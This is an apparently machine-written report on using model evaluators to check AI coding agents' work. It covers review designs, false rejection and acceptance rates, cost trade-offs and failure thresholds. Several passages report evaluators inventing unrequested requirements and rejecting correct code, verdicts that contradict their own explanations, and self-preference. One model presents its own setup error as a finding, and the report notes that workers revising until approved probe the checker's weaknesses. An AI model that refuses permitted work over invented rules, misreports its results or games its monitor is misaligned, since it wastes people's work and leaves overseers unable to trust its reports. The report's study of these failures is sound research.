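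Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the feature raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. In the company's internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint presentations. The 10-point gain is the best case, and the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the added cost. The larger gains on hard problems fit the engineer's experience with Opus 4.6.

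### Instructions, reminders, self-checks and separate review

Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of ways to organise checking. They tested 17 designs with seven models, two each from the Qwen and DeepSeek families and one each from the GLM, Kimi and MiniMax families. The workers attempted 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line work, and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, usually three times each. Without added checking, the workers solved an average of 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

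The designs fall into four groups. The first instructs the worker at the start to run its product instead of only rereading the code. The second sends reminders during the work. Without prompting, workers ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of their editing steps before editing again or stopping. The third reopens the work when the worker tries to finish and makes it check again. In the fourth, a separate model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviews the work in a fresh context and returns its findings.

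Zhang and colleagues also had people compare results produced with and without extra checking on 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as a playable game and a spreadsheet. The people did not know which version had extra checking. Net preference is the share of comparisons that the checked version won minus the share it lost. The table gives costs, including any review and revision, as multiples of the cost without extra checking.

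| Design | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Cost | Gain on SWE-bench (points) | Cost | Net preference on visual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94 | −3.2 |
| Reminders | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89 | −3.2 |
| Request to recheck before time runs out | 4.8 | 1.13 | 4.1 | 1.20 | +2.7 |
| Rejection without a reason | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56 | not tested |
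| Separate review | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04 | +13.2 to +23.8 |

Instructions and reminders are worth having even if their average effect is small, because they cost almost nothing and sometimes save money, since workers that check early write less. Asking a worker to inspect its changes at the end was the least useful self-check, with gains of 0.7 and 0.5 points.

The rejections without a reason are a useful control, because the harness told the worker that an automated check had found the task incomplete when no check had taken place. In one version of the design, workers changed files after 86% to 96% of these messages, and accuracy still rose. On SWE-bench, the best of these designs gained 6.2 points, almost as much as the best separate review (6.6). Part of an evaluator's benefit may therefore come from making the worker continue. The separate review cost far less,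 since it could approve finished work and point to the fault when it objected. It also gained more on Terminal-Bench.

In tests by Lu and colleagues, models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. This is one reason not to rely on self-checks as workers improve.

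#### Which models gained

The gains varied widely between models. On SWE-bench, separate review raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's score by 14 to 21 points. Excluding Kimi lowers the range of average gains from 3.9–6.6 points to 1.9–4.8. Qwen3.7-Max gained nothing from one form of review and lost a point with another, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Flash each lost about three points under one form. On Terminal-Bench, both DeepSeek models gained nothing from one form of review, GLM-5.2 gained nothing from another, and Kimi lost a point.

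Each model made about 90 runs per design on each benchmark, so one extra success changes its score by about one percentage point. A difference of several points for a single model could easily be due to chance. The average gains from separate review are more reliable because they combine seven models and appear on both benchmarks.

The result on visual tasks depends heavily on Qwen3.8-Max, for which raters favoured the reviewed version by 71 to 92 points. For the other six models, the average net preference was 4 to 13 points, depending on the form of review. That is still better than the other designs, but much less than the headline figure of up to 23.8 points.

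#### What the evaluator should see

Two of the review designs showed the evaluator only the task and the changes, and two also gave it the full record of the worker's reasoning and actions. The record helped on Terminal-Bench, where gains rose from 5.9 and 6.9 points to 8.4 and 9.5. On SWE-bench, it raised one gain from 5.1 to 6.1 and lowered the other from 6.6 to 3.9. On the visual tasks, raters preferred the work produced when the evaluator didn't see the record. Including the record also made the evaluator 29% to 43% more expensive, so Zhang and colleagues recommend showing only the task and the changes. The Terminal-Bench result is still a reason to test both approaches on one's own work, since some command-line tasks involve running services and system settings that a list of changed files may not fully describe.

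For visual work, the evaluator needs to look at the result. When Zhang and colleagues required it to view the rendered product, net preference rose from 21.2 to 23.8 points when the evaluator did not have the worker's record, and from 13.2 to 21.6 when it did. For moving scenes, their instructions require images from two separate moments, since a frozen animation can look perfect in a single image. Anthropic's engineer ran into a similar limit with the music program, where Claude could test the controls but could not hear the music.

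#### More rounds and more evaluators

On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of review rounds and the number of evaluators. When there were several evaluators, an objection from any one of them sent the work back with all the findings.

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two evaluators, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
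| Four evaluators, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One evaluator, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One evaluator, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Going from one evaluator to four costs 15 cents more per attempt and solves 3.1 more tasks in 100, or about $5 per extra success. Going from one round to four costs about $9 per extra success. The evaluators themselves cost about 14 cents per attempt in both cases. Four rounds cost more because the worker resumes after each one, whereas four simultaneous reports lead to a single revision. The effect of extra rounds also varies by model. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%.

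#### Limits of the comparison

In this study's standard review, if the evaluator objected, the worker revised its work once and the harness accepted the new version without another review. The gains therefore measure how much the feedback improved the work, not how many wrong or right changes an evaluator would have stopped if it could block them.

Zhang and colleagues also chose tasks of varying difficulty, including some with room for improvement. Gains would probably be smaller on routine changes that the worker nearly always gets right. All the reviews used one evaluator model, and none of the workers came from Anthropic or OpenAI. In one run, the evaluator correctly found that cancelled jobs did not finish cleaning up, but the worker reached its 45-minute time limit before completing a repair.

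### Checking only where it pays

The relative cost of an evaluation depends mainly on how much work it checks. *Sherlock* (2025) found that a single evaluator could multiply the cost of producing an output by up to 53 and the time by up to 29. Zhang and colleagues' reviews added at most 25% to the cost, because each one followed a long coding session and used a cheap model. The relative cost is high again if an evaluator checks every small step of a session.

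*SWE-Verifier* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to avoid this by checking the worker's next action before it runs, instead of the finished work. A small model (4 billion parameters), trained on 30,000 scored actions, rates each proposed action. The action runs if its rating is high; otherwise the worker proposes alternatives and the small model picks one. The table gives results for two workers on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

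| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Worker's model compares options at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Untrained small model compares options at every step | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Trained small model compares options at selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Worker's model picks the best of three complete attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |

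The selective method intervened at 3.4% of the steps with MiniMax and 3.6% with DeepSeek. Its gains of about 1.7 points, or eight or nine tasks in 500, are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but they appeared with both workers. Zou and colleagues left the small model out of the costs, treating it as free because it ran on their own machines.

Training was not essential to the improvement. Without it, the same small model reached 76.9% with MiniMax at 1.20 times the cost, but it intervened at 13% of the steps. Training mainly taught the model to intervene less often.

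The last row of the table shows that at least one of the three attempts was right on 82.2% of the tasks for MiniMax and 80.6% for DeepSeek. A perfect evaluator would have reached those figures. The real one achieved very little of the possible gain with MiniMax and about a fifth of it with DeepSeek.

Zou and colleagues' cost formula explains why checking every step is so expensive. Suppose that reading input makes up 80% of a run's cost and writing output 20%, that the worker offers three options at each checked step, and that rereading stored input costs a fifth of the normal price. If the worker's own model compares the options and writes twice as much as the worker does in a normal step, the formula reduces to this:

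cost = (1 − z) × (1 + 1.92c)

Here c is the share of steps checked and z is the share by which better decisions shorten the run. Checking every step (c = 1) multiplies the cost by 2.92 if the run stays the same length, and the run would have to be 66% shorter to break even. The largest reductions Zou and colleagues observed were 17% and 19%. Checking 5% of the steps multiplies the cost by 1.10. With a free small model, the formula's factor of 1.92 falls to 0.72. The formula is only a rough guide, since it predicts a cost multiplier of about 1.02 for the selective method with MiniMax, but the measured multiplier was 1.09.

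The placement of checks matters as well as their number. In a pilot with one run per setting, checking only the final steps of each task solved 76.6% of tasks at 1.29 times the cost, while checking every fifth step solved 75.0% at 1.39 times. More checking could make results worse. On a subset of 202 harder-to-predict tasks, one trained version of the small model solved 72.3% when it intervened at fewer than 1% of the steps. When it intervened at every step, it solved 67.2%, slightly less than the worker alone (68.5%). Zou and colleagues suggest this is because the model had learned from very different options, whereas the options from a single worker often differ only slightly.

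*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives a rule for deciding when finished work needs an expensive check. A cheap check first scores each piece of work from 0 to 1. The harness accepts work with a high score, rejects work with a low one, and sends only the uncertain work in between to the expensive check. In the shop, a small model might score every change, and only changes scoring between 0.2 and 0.95 would get a full evaluation of the running product. The derivation assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that nine in ten changes scored 0.9 would pass the expensive check. A team has to measure calibration on its own changes before it relies on the limits.

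It can also decide by type of change. Suppose an evaluation costs $2, catches 60% of faulty changes, and rejects 5% of correct ones. Each rejection leads to a $10 revision that fixes any fault, and a fault that reaches customers costs $200.

| Share of changes that are wrong | Loss avoided per change | Cost of evaluation and revisions per change | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $24.00 | $3.60 | $20.40 |
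| 5% | $6.00 | $2.78 | $3.22 |
| 2% | $2.40 | $2.61 | −$0.21 |

The evaluator breaks even when the worker's error rate is about 2.2%. Switching to a better worker can therefore turn the evaluator into overhead, even if the evaluator is as good as before. The cost of a fault matters just as much. If a fault in the payment code costs $5,000, the evaluation avoids an average loss of $60 per change at the same 2% error rate, and the shop should keep it.

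The shop can use this calculation only if it knows how often the worker is wrong, and it stops learning that once it stops checking. It should therefore keep examining a random sample of the changes it no longer evaluates routinely. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if 100 changes contain no faults, the true share of wrong changes could still be about 3%, which is above the break-even point. Lowering that upper limit to 2.2% would take about 140 faultless changes.

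## How often model evaluators are wrong

The shop assumed in its break-even calculation that its evaluator catches 60% of faulty changes and rejects 5% of correct ones. Measured rates vary widely. To judge how far to trust a verdict, a team needs to know both its evaluator's error rates and how often the worker is right.

### From error rates to trust

Suppose a share p of the worker's changes are right, and the evaluator accepts a share s of the right changes and a share f of the wrong ones. Then ps of all changes are right and accepted, and (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted, so:

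share of accepted changes that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here are the results for an evaluator that accepts 95% of right changes (s = 0.95) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.20):

| Right before the check (p) | Right among accepted changes | Right among rejected changes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 6% |
| 80% | 95% | 20% |
| 95% | 99% | 54% |

The evaluator has the same error rates in all three rows. When the worker is right half the time, one accepted change in six is wrong, but nearly every rejection is correct. When the worker is right 95% of the time, almost all accepted changes are right, but more than half of the rejections are mistakes. Out of 2,000 changes from that worker, the evaluator rejects 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 95 of the 1,900 right ones.

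The same result is easier to work with as odds. Let s be the share of right changes the evaluator accepts, and f the share of wrong changes it accepts. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a change is right by s/f, here 4.75. Rejection divides them by (1 − f)/(1 − s), here 16. So when the worker produces more than 16 right changes for every wrong one, meaning about 94% of its changes are right, most rejections are false. If that share rises to 99%, the evaluator has to reject fewer than 0.8% of right changes to keep false rejections below half of all rejections.

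Overall accuracy doesn't show how many wrong changes an evaluator lets through. In the example with 2,000 changes, the evaluator gives the correct verdict on 1,885 (94%) and lets through 20 wrong changes. A script that accepts everything would be correct on 1,900 (95%) but would let through all 100 wrong changes.

### Models that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both error rates for five models from 2024 and 2025. They took more than 700 small programming tasks from three collections and paired a correct program with a faulty one for each. The models read each program, without running any code, and judged whether it met the task description. One prompt required only a yes or no, another also required an explanation, and the longest required an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

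These are the results for MBPP, the largest collection, with about 500 tasks:

| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Faulty programs accepted: verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 3.7% | about 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
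| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% |

In all three collections, every model rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest. Asking only for an explanation had a less uniform effect, and it made Mistral accept correct code more often. The longest prompt may suggest that the code is faulty, since its later steps apply only if the model has answered no.

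A stricter evaluator isn't necessarily worse, because a team may accept more false rejections in exchange for fewer false acceptances. The difference s − f helps show whether an evaluator has become worse or only stricter. It is zero for an evaluator that treats right and wrong work alike. Between the shortest and the longest prompt, it fell only from 35 to 32 percentage points for Claude, so the model mostly became stricter. For GPT-4o it fell from 60 points to 12, so the model also lost much of its ability to tell correct programs from faulty ones. At a gate where 95% of changes are right, GPT-4o with the longest prompt would reject 88% of all changes, and 94% of those rejections would be mistakes.

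#### Invented faults

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave in 4,190 false rejections. In 48%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without naming an input that would show it. In another 14%, it added a requirement that the description didn't contain. In the shop, for example, an evaluator might reject correct pagination because customers can't choose the page size, even though nobody asked for that option. In 13%, the model claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code should have "less than or equal to", and in 12% it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

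Some of these rejections may be more reasonable than the figures suggest, because a short description can allow several behaviours and the "correct" program has only one of them. This ambiguity, which Jin and Chen acknowledge, and the age of the models are reasons to treat the highest rates with caution.

Newer evidence shows the same lopsided pattern. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a replication on audited benchmarks, describes RTLReview-Bench, in which 12 current models reviewed pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Simulation had confirmed which modules were correct. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If 95% of the work were correct, between 28% and 92% of rejections would be mistaken at those rates. The choice of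 model therefore matters a great deal, but a team that tests only whether an evaluator catches bugs would see little difference between most of these models.

#### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen also tried a way to catch false rejections. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, the harness runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the description. The harness overturns the rejection if the original passes and the fix fails, or if both pass with the same outputs, which shows the fix was unnecessary. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the harness returns to the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, at most twice.

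The average false rejection rate across the five models fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. False acceptance rates rose slightly in most cases, for example from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o on HumanEval.

These gains are larger than a team should expect from a real gate. The benchmark's tests come close to defining what counts as correct, so the filter largely replaces the model's verdict with the benchmark's own answers. A team with tests that good would have less need for a model's opinion. The generated tests are the part a real gate could use, and a wrong one can uphold a false rejection. Still, the principle is sound and easy to apply: a claimed fault that doesn't change any output is weak grounds for sending work back.

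#### Explanations that don't fit the verdict

An explanation is useful to the worker only if it is accurate. When the models correctly rejected faulty programs, their explanations described the visible symptom more than 90% of the time but matched the recorded type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and collection. The explanations were probably wrong less often than the lower figures suggest. In Jin and Chen's example, a loop that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model explained this correctly but classified the bug as missing logic, whereas the benchmark labeled it a wrong value. A worker could have repaired the loop from that explanation.

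Verdicts that contradict their own explanations are more troublesome. A separate GPT-4o checker found 61 such cases among GPT-4o's own reviews, 93% of which rejected a program after arguing that it was fine. Gemini had 147, 88% of which accepted a program after describing a fault. Anthropic's early evaluators made the same mistake. A harness can catch many of these cases by holding back any acceptance that comes with an unresolved fault.

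### Models that accept faulty patches

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a study at Google, found the opposite balance of errors. An agent wrote 20 patches for each of 50 bugs found by sanitizers, which are tools that watch a running program for errors such as reading memory before anything has been stored there. Of the 1,000 patches, 504 passed the test that reproduced the bug. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared each of these with a rubric for that bug and rejected 219 (43.5%).

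At least five of the rejections were mistaken, because they cited compilation errors in patches that had already run and passed. To measure the errors, three people independently rated 115 of the passing patches with the same rubrics, then discussed any disagreements until they agreed.

| | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People find the patch valid | 41 | 3 |
| People find the patch invalid | 22 | 49 |

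The model falsely rejected 7% of the valid patches and falsely accepted 31% of the invalid ones. Of its 52 rejections, 49 were right, so most of the 219 rejections were probably right too. Its acceptances are a bigger problem, because people would have rejected about a third of the 285 patches it accepted if the same proportions hold.

The model and the people agreed on 90 of the 115 patches (78%). Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The model accepted 55% of the patches and the people 38%, and two unrelated sets of verdicts in those proportions would agree 49% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the actual agreement covers:

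kappa = (0.78 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.57

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the 81 patches where the three people agreed from the start, kappa was 0.75 and the model falsely accepted 17% of the invalid patches. Many of its mistakes were therefore on patches that people also found hard.

Patches had to meet a demanding standard to avoid being labeled "invalid". The stated reason for about 61% of the model's rejections was a breach of the rubric's specific rules, on matters such as coding style and where the change belonged. For 27%, it was that the patch hid the symptom or missed the cause. One sample rubric required a variable to have a starting value and specified the file and form in which to set it, so a patch could stop the bug and still break the rule.

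#### What the rubric contributes

People also disagree when they lack shared criteria. In a preliminary test, three of the researchers each wrote a rubric for five bugs and used it to rate 52 patches. Their agreement was poor, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.31. When three other people rated the same patches with one carefully written rubric, kappa was 0.66.

Gemini drafted the 50 rubrics for the main study, and people had to edit 44 of them. They removed unnecessary constraints from 31 and, in 10, loosened requirements that only the original developer's fix would have met. The edits raised the share of valid patches the evaluator accepted from 66% to 93%, and its agreement with people (kappa) from 0.38 to 0.57. When the evaluator was given the developer's own patch for comparison instead of a rubric, kappa was 0.39. A model can therefore invent requirements when it writes the criteria as well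 as when it judges a patch, and a person can remove them from the rubric once, before the evaluator applies it to every patch.

People editing a rubric can also delete too much. One of the constraints they removed was "Changes must be minimal". The raters then disagreed with one another about unnecessary changes in 9 patches, and the model disagreed with their joint verdict about such changes in another 9 cases. Shi and colleagues now propose a general rule that patches with unnecessary changes are invalid. Whether or not a team adopts that rule, its rubric has to state whether such patches are valid, because otherwise each evaluator will decide separately.

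These results probably differ from Jin and Chen's for several reasons. Google's patches had already passed a test, so the remaining faults were subtle. The rubrics specified which objections the model should not raise. The models also differed. Model evaluators are too strict in some setups and too lenient in others, so it isn't safe to assume either about a new setup.

### Judging what an agent did

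Evaluators often have to judge an agent's whole run, recorded as a series of actions and screenshots. Several benchmarks from 2026 report that models agree closely with people on this task. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile phones, a model judged 100 runs against itemised criteria and agreed with a person on 97% of the success verdicts (kappa 0.94). In *EVIDENT* (2026), three models sorted 126 runs into four outcomes and matched the human labels 88% to 92% of the time.

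These figures are better than Gemini's on the patches, probably because the questions are narrower. For example, whether an alarm is set for seven o'clock has one answer, and the last screenshot may show it. EVIDENT's results support this explanation. Its judges and the human raters seldom disagreed about whether the agent had finished the task, but they disagreed more often about whether the on-screen evidence supported the agent's claims, particularly when that evidence was an icon, an image or the layout of a page.

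At the vague end of the range, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports how 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. A relatively small model trained on the human ratings outperformed the leading models by up to 27%, which suggests that the leading models did poorly partly because they lacked information about what the scientists valued.

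A high agreement figure can also depend on how the researchers counted. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a model judged whether agents had reached their subgoals, and its verdicts agreed with those of human raters at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. However, the raters could also answer "ambiguous", and each such answer counted as agreement with the model. The true agreement is therefore lower, by an amount that depends on how many cases were ambiguous. Those are also the cases where the evaluator's behavior matters most when it is used in a gate.

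Human labellers disagree with each other, which limits what we can learn by comparing an evaluator's verdicts with theirs. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students labelled 931 runs as successes or failures, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. If an evaluator agrees with one person 88% of the time on similar work, that figure doesn't show whether the evaluator or the person made the errors.

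### Order, length and authorship

A model's verdict can shift for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. When a model compares two candidates, its verdict may depend on the order in which they appear, and it may rate a longer answer above a shorter one that says the same thing. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* traces the study of both effects to Zheng and colleagues (2023). It also cites Moon and colleagues (2025), who found that surface features of code changed verdicts about its correctness.

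Position matters mainly when an evaluator chooses among several attempts. The harness can present each pair in both orders and count a preference only if the evaluator picks the same attempt both times. Bias toward longer changes is harder to correct, because a longer change may do more. Testing the evaluator on a correct change with and without a page of extra comments will at least show whether comments alone can win approval.

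*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews studies in which models favoured their own judgments even after the researchers allowed for differences in quality. An evaluator that uses the same model as the worker may therefore approve work that a different model would send back.

It is less clear why models do this. One possible explanation is that a model recognizes its own writing and rates it higher. Another is that it favors a certain style, so it both writes that way and rewards it. The second would be harder for a gate to handle, because removing the author's name would have no effect and another model with similar preferences would make the same mistake.

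Models can also overlook flaws in their own experiments. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An evaluator in a checking loop that overlooks a fault in its own measuring setup can likewise record indeterminate results as failures of the work.

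### The argument that checking is easier than doing

A common argument for model evaluators depends on several premises, and at least one of them is often false in real work. The argument is that checking is easier than doing, so a model that can't reliably write the shop's pagination may still reliably judge it.

Using an evaluator agent assumes that recognising a solution takes less effort than finding one. For example, finding two factors of 2,491 takes a search, but confirming that 47 × 53 gives that number takes one multiplication. In software, checking is easier mostly when it proves work wrong. A single repeated order shows that the pagination is faulty, but seeing only correct pages doesn't rule out a fault. Omissions are even harder to check, because an evaluator can't notice what a 2,000-line change leaves out without working out what it should have contained, which is a large part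 of designing it.

It also assumes that the evaluator knows what counts as right. The rule for factors is complete and undisputed. Google's engineers had the bug report and the correct patch but still disagreed until they shared a rubric. For research ideas, there may be no rubric that experts would accept.

The evaluator must then be able to obtain the decisive evidence. A model that only reads a program has to work out what each line does without running it, which takes much the same skill as writing it. Although the programs in Jin and Chen's study were short exercises, every model rejected more than a fifth of the correct ones in each collection, whatever the prompt. Running the program removes much of this difficulty, but the evaluator still has to interpret the result, as GPT-6 Astra's empty answers showed.

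Even easy checks fail if the evaluator shares the worker's misunderstanding, and such correlated errors are common. Unlike a check by multiplication, which has no weak points, a model evaluator has many. A worker that keeps revising until the model approves is, in effect, searching for them and may eventually find one.

Zou and colleagues found that when MiniMax chose among three of its own attempts, it did hardly better than with a single attempt, although at least one of the three was usually correct.

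The argument is strongest when a program does the final check. GNATprove can verify a proof about an encryption routine without being able to write the routine. A model evaluator can get some of the same advantage by looking for an input that breaks the work and having the harness run it. Finding the input may take skill, but anyone can then confirm the fault. If the evaluator finds no such input, its acceptance is only as reliable as its search.

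### Measuring an evaluator before relying on it

Error rates vary so much with the model, the prompt and the work that a team has to measure its own evaluator's, using work for which it already knows the right verdict. Changes that have run in production for months without a repair are good examples of correct work, especially if a person has reviewed them again. For examples of wrong work, the team can plant one realistic fault in a copy of each of these changes. It can also include faults that once reached customers.

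Pairing each correct change with a faulty copy, as Jin and Chen did, keeps the correct and faulty sets equally long and equally difficult. Otherwise an evaluator could score well by rejecting whatever looks complicated. The harness should show the two versions in separate sessions, because an evaluator that sees both can find the fault by comparing them. It should also use the exact prompt that the gate will use, because adding a request for an explanation doubled GPT-4o's false rejections on MBPP, and asking for a fix as well raised them further.

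Suppose the shop tests its evaluator on 100 pairs, each containing a correct change and a faulty one, and it rejects 5 of the correct changes and accepts 20 of the faulty ones. The shop should record the two error rates separately, because a single accuracy figure would apply only to work with the same share of faulty changes. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11% for false rejection and from about 13% to 29% for false acceptance. If the evaluator does accept 20% of faulty changes, and 95% of changes in real work are correct, then between about a third and nearly three-quarters of its rejections could be of correct work. A team that wants to act on rejections automatically therefore needs several hundred correct changes in its test.

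The choice of faults matters at least as much as their number. With the shortest prompt, Mistral accepted 6.7% of the faulty programs in HumanEval and 40% of those in QuixBugs. If the planted faults are easier to find than the worker's real ones, the measured false acceptance rate will be too low. Measuring the rate separately for each kind of fault, such as missing requirements, boundary errors and slow queries, shows where a script should supplement the evaluator.

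When people supply the correct verdicts, they should work from the same material as the evaluator. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 agent runs using the same instructions, completion criteria and database records as the model, without seeing its verdicts. If the experts had known more than the model, a disagreement might have reflected the model's lack of information instead of poor judgment. A team can also deliberately give the people extra information to find out whether the evaluator should have it.

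The rates apply only to the setup the team measured, so a new model, rubric or kind of task calls for a new measurement. *Skill Coverage* (2026) describes a sensible order in which the researchers first check that people agree with one another, then compare the model with them on a sample, and only then settle on the prompt and evidence format for the full set. If a team improves the prompt by studying the model's mistakes on the test pairs, it should measure the final version on pairs it has not used before.

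#### Scores and base rates

Some evaluators return a score instead of a verdict, and teams easily misread it. In Epoch's tests, the leading models met 65% of the rubric's items on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. The score measured how much of the rubric the work met, not how likely the work was to be acceptable. A top benchmark ranking doesn't guarantee acceptable work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in a later round, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

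A team can turn scores into probabilities by grouping past changes by score and counting how many in each group were right. Suppose half of the changes in the test pairs are right, but 75% of those with a score near 0.9 are. A score near 0.9 then triples the odds that a change is right, from even to 3 to 1. The 75% figure applies only where half of all changes are right. At a gate where 95% are right, the odds start at 19 to 1 and the same score raises them to 57 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

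The calculation needs p, which a team can estimate from the share of changes that the evaluator accepts, a:

p = (a − f) / (s − f)

In Shi and colleagues' study, the model accepted 285 of the 504 passing patches, so a is 0.565. With s at 0.93 and f at 0.31, p comes to 0.41, so probably only about 41% of the patches were valid. This is close to the 38% that people found in the labelled sample. The estimate is unreliable when s and f are close together. For GPT-4o with the longest prompt, they were only 12 points apart, so a 2-point shift in the acceptance rate would move the estimate of p by about 17 points.

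## How many failures should stop or reverse the work

"Three failures" can mean that a test failed all three times the harness ran it on the same code, that the evaluator rejected three versions the worker submitted, or that the shop's monitoring recorded three bad readings since a release. Knowing a suitable threshold for one of these counts does not help in choosing thresholds for the others.

| What the harness counts | What changes between failures | What the count helps to decide |
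|---|---|---|
| Reruns of one check | Nothing in the work | Whether the failure is real |
| Revisions | The worker's code | Whether another attempt is worth making |
| Readings after release | The traffic and the time of day | Whether to restore the old version |

The harness needs to count failures of the test tools separately from the worker's own failures. Otherwise, two load generator crashes would use up two of the worker's three attempts.

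### Rerunning a check on unchanged work

Flaky tests, which give different results on the same version of the code, are common even in well-run projects. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) cites a Google report that flaky tests made 3.5% of the company's automated test runs fail. The paper also found that tests written by language models were often flakier than a project's existing ones, so false failures should be more common when agents write the tests. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), language models struggled to identify flaky tests by reading them, partly because the cause may be in a helper function that the test calls. The usual method is still to run the test again, which takes computing time.

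If a test fails a correct change 2% of the time and its runs are independent, a correct change will fail twice in a row 4 times in 10,000, and three times in a row 8 times in a million (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02). After three failures in a row, the harness can safely treat the change as the cause.

Repeated failures are weaker evidence against a change when a lasting fault in the test environment could cause them all. Suppose the test database is down for 1% of changes and stays down during the reruns. A sound change then fails three times in a row about 1% of the time, more than a thousand times as often as it would if the failures were independent. If 5% of changes break the test, the probability that a change with three failures is faulty is 84%, not the 99.98% calculated by assuming independence. Seven more runs while the database is down would leave the probability at 84%. Running the test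 on the last released version, or in a new environment, would show whether the fault is in the change or the environment.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a limit of three attempts on coding agents. When the service that runs an agent's commands failed, their harness retried up to twice, after waits of one and two seconds. The service recovered in all 102 runs with a temporary fault. In 101 runs with a lasting fault, the harness used up its retries and the fault remained. The temporary faults always ended after two failed calls, so the third attempt was bound to succeed. Agents without the rule also recovered in all 102 runs. Chen and colleagues note that the result can't show that three attempts are enough for faults of other lengths.

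Their rule repeats only harmless queries, though, which is worth copying because repeating an edit or a payment could carry it out twice. For anything else, it tests whether the service is available instead. In ten runs of their main experiment, an agent made too few retries and handed the task to a person without saving any code, although the service would have recovered after two failed calls.

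Reruns can also hide a real fault. Suppose a change sometimes makes two orders placed in the same second swap places, and the test detects this in 30% of its runs. A harness that accepts a change if any of three runs passes will let 97% of such faulty changes through.

When a test fails and then passes, the likely explanation depends on how often that test fails sound work. With the test that fails sound work 2% of the time, 10,000 changes would produce about 194 such results from sound changes and 21 from changes with the intermittent fault, so the change is probably fine. With a test that fails sound work once in 10,000 runs, only one such result would come from a sound change, and 21 would still come from faulty ones. Rerunning a reliable test until it passes therefore discards good evidence of an intermittent fault.

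A team can measure a test's reliability by running it regularly on the released version, where most failures will be false. If a normally reliable test passes on some runs and fails on others, the team should block the change until somebody has explained why.

### Letting the worker try again

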